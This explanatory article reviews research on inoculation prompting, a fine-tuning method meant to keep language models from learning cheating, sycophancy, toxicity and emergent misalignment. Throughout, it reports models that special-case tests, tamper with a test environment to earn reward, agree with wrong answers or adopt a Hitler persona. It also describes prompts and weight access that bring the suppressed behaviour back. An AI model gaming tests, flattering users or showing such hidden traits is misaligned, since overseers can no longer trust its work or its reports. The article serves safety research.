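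After ordinary SFT on 1,000 such examples, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model often confirmed wrong answers too. Most inoculation instructions that told it to treat the user's solution as correct reduced this sycophancy on the same kind of problem and others. They usually lowered accuracy slightly on greatest common divisors and raised it on a different arithmetic task. Wichers and colleagues also tried seven warnings that the user might be wrong, used only at test time, and the best of them reduced sycophancy only slightly.

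One successful instruction was a note that the solution above was correct. This was true of every training example, so the note gave the model a reason to agree. That reason was absent when a user later proposed a wrong answer.

The wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation suppressed the behavior the instruction described, which was not always the behavior the developer wanted to remove. For example, instructions to praise the user reduced praise but did not reduce agreement with wrong answers.

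### Code and toxic replies

Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen 2 base model on the Python problems using only cheating answers. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model still wrote more correct programs than before training. They suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without learning to cheat.

The toxicity experiment used Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Four of five instructions to write a mean or harassing reply made the trained model less abusive in normal use than the test-time warning did, and also made it slightly more persuasive. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not work.

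### Choosing an instruction in advance

If inoculation works by eliciting the behaviour, a developer can compare candidate instructions before training. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour in the original model, then correlated that strength with how well the instruction protected the trained model. The correlation was 0.57 for code with a Mixtral model, 0.57 for arithmetic, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for restaurant reviews.

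These figures include neutral and irrelevant instructions, which elicit little of the unwanted behavior and do little to prevent the model from learning it. The figures may therefore show mainly that relevant instructions work better than irrelevant ones, which is less useful for choosing among relevant ones. The code comparison also covered only ten instructions, and with so few, a correlation of at least 0.57 would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

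The rule failed in several cases. None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, probably because it had never learned to follow instructions, yet some protected it well. An example of a cheating solution elicited no cheating from Mixtral but was still effective in training. In arithmetic, three instructions elicited a lot of sycophancy but gave little protection. Still, the arithmetic instructions that didn't raise sycophancy before training all proved ineffective, so the rule can at least help eliminate some poor candidates.

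Safety training can also interfere with inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tested instructions meant to elicit harmful advice and found that they often failed, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten variants before settling on one that told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The paper also proposes replacing the written instruction with a small set of extra weights, which users cannot type.

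### Parallel experiments and the mechanism

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently developed the same method and named it. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead had the opposite result. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly, but it did not have this effect on a smaller Qwen model.

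They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect on three datasets. When prompted without the instruction after training, the models still showed the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. To remove the insecure code as well, a developer would need an instruction that described it.

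Two further tests support the idea that the instruction has to elicit the behaviour. In the first, an instruction that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the errors in the code gave no protection against emergent misalignment. In the second, Tan and colleagues taught a model to associate made-up characters with habits, such as Bob with speaking Spanish. An instruction that depended on such an association protected the model only if the model had first learned it. The second test is good evidence because the wording of the instruction stayed the same and only its effect on the model changed.

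It is less clear how the instruction should relate to the data. One hypothesis is that cheating on request is obedient, so training on it does not teach the model to disregard what people want. But Wichers and colleagues trained a model to disobey by adding cheating instructions to honest examples, and found that this did not significantly harm performance on the task. In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a joint post by the two teams, one of the researchers took this as evidence for another hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating persona.

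The two teams got conflicting results on mixed data. Wichers and colleagues used one instruction for a set of programs, half honest and half cheating, and it worked well. Tan and colleagues trained on 6,000 insecure programs that followed a secret trigger and 6,000 secure programs that did not. Telling the model to be evil, which fitted only half of these examples, was much less effective than telling it that the bad behaviour followed an unusual token.

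Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes leaving the instruction out of the clean examples, meaning those without the unwanted trait. If every training prompt contains the instruction, the model never sees how it should behave without it. In these experiments, only 5% of the examples were clean. Repeating them without the instruction until they made up a quarter of the training set reduced the unwanted trait to about the level of models trained only on clean data. It also preserved more of the wanted trait.

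### Retests on larger models

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated three experiments by Wichers and colleagues, using models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and this version with clean examples. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with inoculation, first on prompts that do not request the behaviour and then on prompts that contain the inoculation instruction or a close variant. The figures are averages over three runs, and lower is better.

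| Behaviour | Model | Normal prompts | Prompts with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating programs (%) | Qwen 3.6 | 96.3 → 4.9 | 96.1 → 75.6 |
| | Gemma 4 | 98.5 → 5.3 | 97.5 → 80.1 |
| | OLMo 3.1 | 87.1 → 5.7 | 93.6 → 80.9 |
| Agreeing with wrong arithmetic (%) | Qwen 3.6 | 29.8 → 17.7 | 73.2 → 50.3 |
| | OLMo 3.1 | 14.9 → 14.7 | 22.5 → 32.9 |
| Harassment (score from 0 to 100) | Qwen 3.6 | 24.7 → 18.2 | 60.2 → 25.4 |
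| | Gemma 4 | 22.8 → 19.5 | 59.2 → 24.8 |
| | OLMo 3.1 | 8.8 → 20.3 | 81.8 → 26.4 |

Inoculation nearly eliminated cheating in code on normal prompts, although the clean examples may explain part of the drop. The results for sycophancy were much weaker. Qwen improved, OLMo did not, and Gemma was left out because the training data had not made it sycophantic. OLMo also became more abusive on normal prompts with inoculation than without it.

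The cheating results do not follow the rule for choosing instructions. Before training, the instruction made Gemma cheat on 96.9% of the problems and Qwen on only 31.5%, yet inoculation protected both almost equally well. The clean examples may have made the strength of the instruction matter less.

### Bringing the behaviour back

Since the method ties bad behaviour to an instruction, a user who gives that instruction may get the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues tested this by giving the inoculation instruction to models trained with and without it. Inoculation made no significant difference in arithmetic or in two of three coding models, and it made the Reddit model less abusive when given the instruction. But a Qwen 2.5 base model cheated more when asked, and the restaurant model relied more on ambiance. The Qwen 2.5 model also complied more often with a separate set of harmful requests,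 though this result came from a single training run.

The results of the retests by Africa and Holmes were also mixed. When asked to misbehave, the inoculated models usually did so less than models with ordinary fine-tuning, but they still cheated on 76% to 81% of programming problems. A programmer who asks for code that passes one test may want only that, so the greater danger is that a prompt that doesn't ask for misbehaviour triggers it anyway.

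In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation on a model whose training data led it to identify itself as Hitler. Without inoculation, the model did this 31% of the time. After inoculation, some prompts raised the rate to nearly 100%. The behaviour also returned at substantial rates under prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation instruction, it returned only under prompts worded very closely to that instruction, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the instruction.

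*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain why a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation instruction can still bring back the behaviour. Prompts that recovered more of the behaviour produced activity inside the model closer to that produced by the inoculation instruction. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so they may well produce similar activity.

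Africa and Holmes tried to prevent users from bringing back the unwanted trait by typing the training instruction. They used an invented token instead, which they trained to represent the trait and removed before use. In a test with reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English instruction made a conventionally inoculated Qwen model give misaligned answers 32% of the time. With the invented token, the figure was 0.1%. The token only slightly reduced sycophancy. On normal prompts, Qwen agreed with 27.4% of wrong arithmetic answers, compared with 29.8% without any inoculation. An attacker with access to the weights could also recover much of the bad sports advice from Gemma and some of it from OLMo, which suggests that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

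In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah instead trained the model further to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. They report that this consistency training reduced the remaining misalignment with little compute.

### Use in reinforcement learning

Inoculation prompting is harder to apply in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers are fixed and an instruction to cheat cannot make them worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so the instruction can lead it to cheat more, and the reward then reinforces the cheating.

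*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation prompting on two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that solved number puzzles in an environment where they could also tamper with the test. Given an instruction that pointed to this loophole, the models exploited it in nearly 100% of cases during training. When the researchers removed the instruction, cheating almost disappeared. But a model that cheats on nearly every training problem gets little practice at solving them honestly.

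A variant called recontextualization partly avoids this drawback. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then is trained on those answers under a prompt that permits it. The model learns to associate any cheating that still occurs with the permissive prompt.

Developers also cannot predict every shortcut that reinforcement learning will find. A general instruction to obtain reward by any means would cover them all, but a member of Wichers's team reported in the joint post's discussion that such instructions worked less well than specific ones. The models probably did not know which tricks would earn reward, so the instruction did not elicit those tricks at the start. In the coding and Reddit experiments, longer training seemed to weaken the protection, which is a concern for much longer reinforcement learning runs.

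Despite these problems, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes. They also cite a 2026 comparison by Wong and colleagues in which the technique only partially protected against reward hacking.
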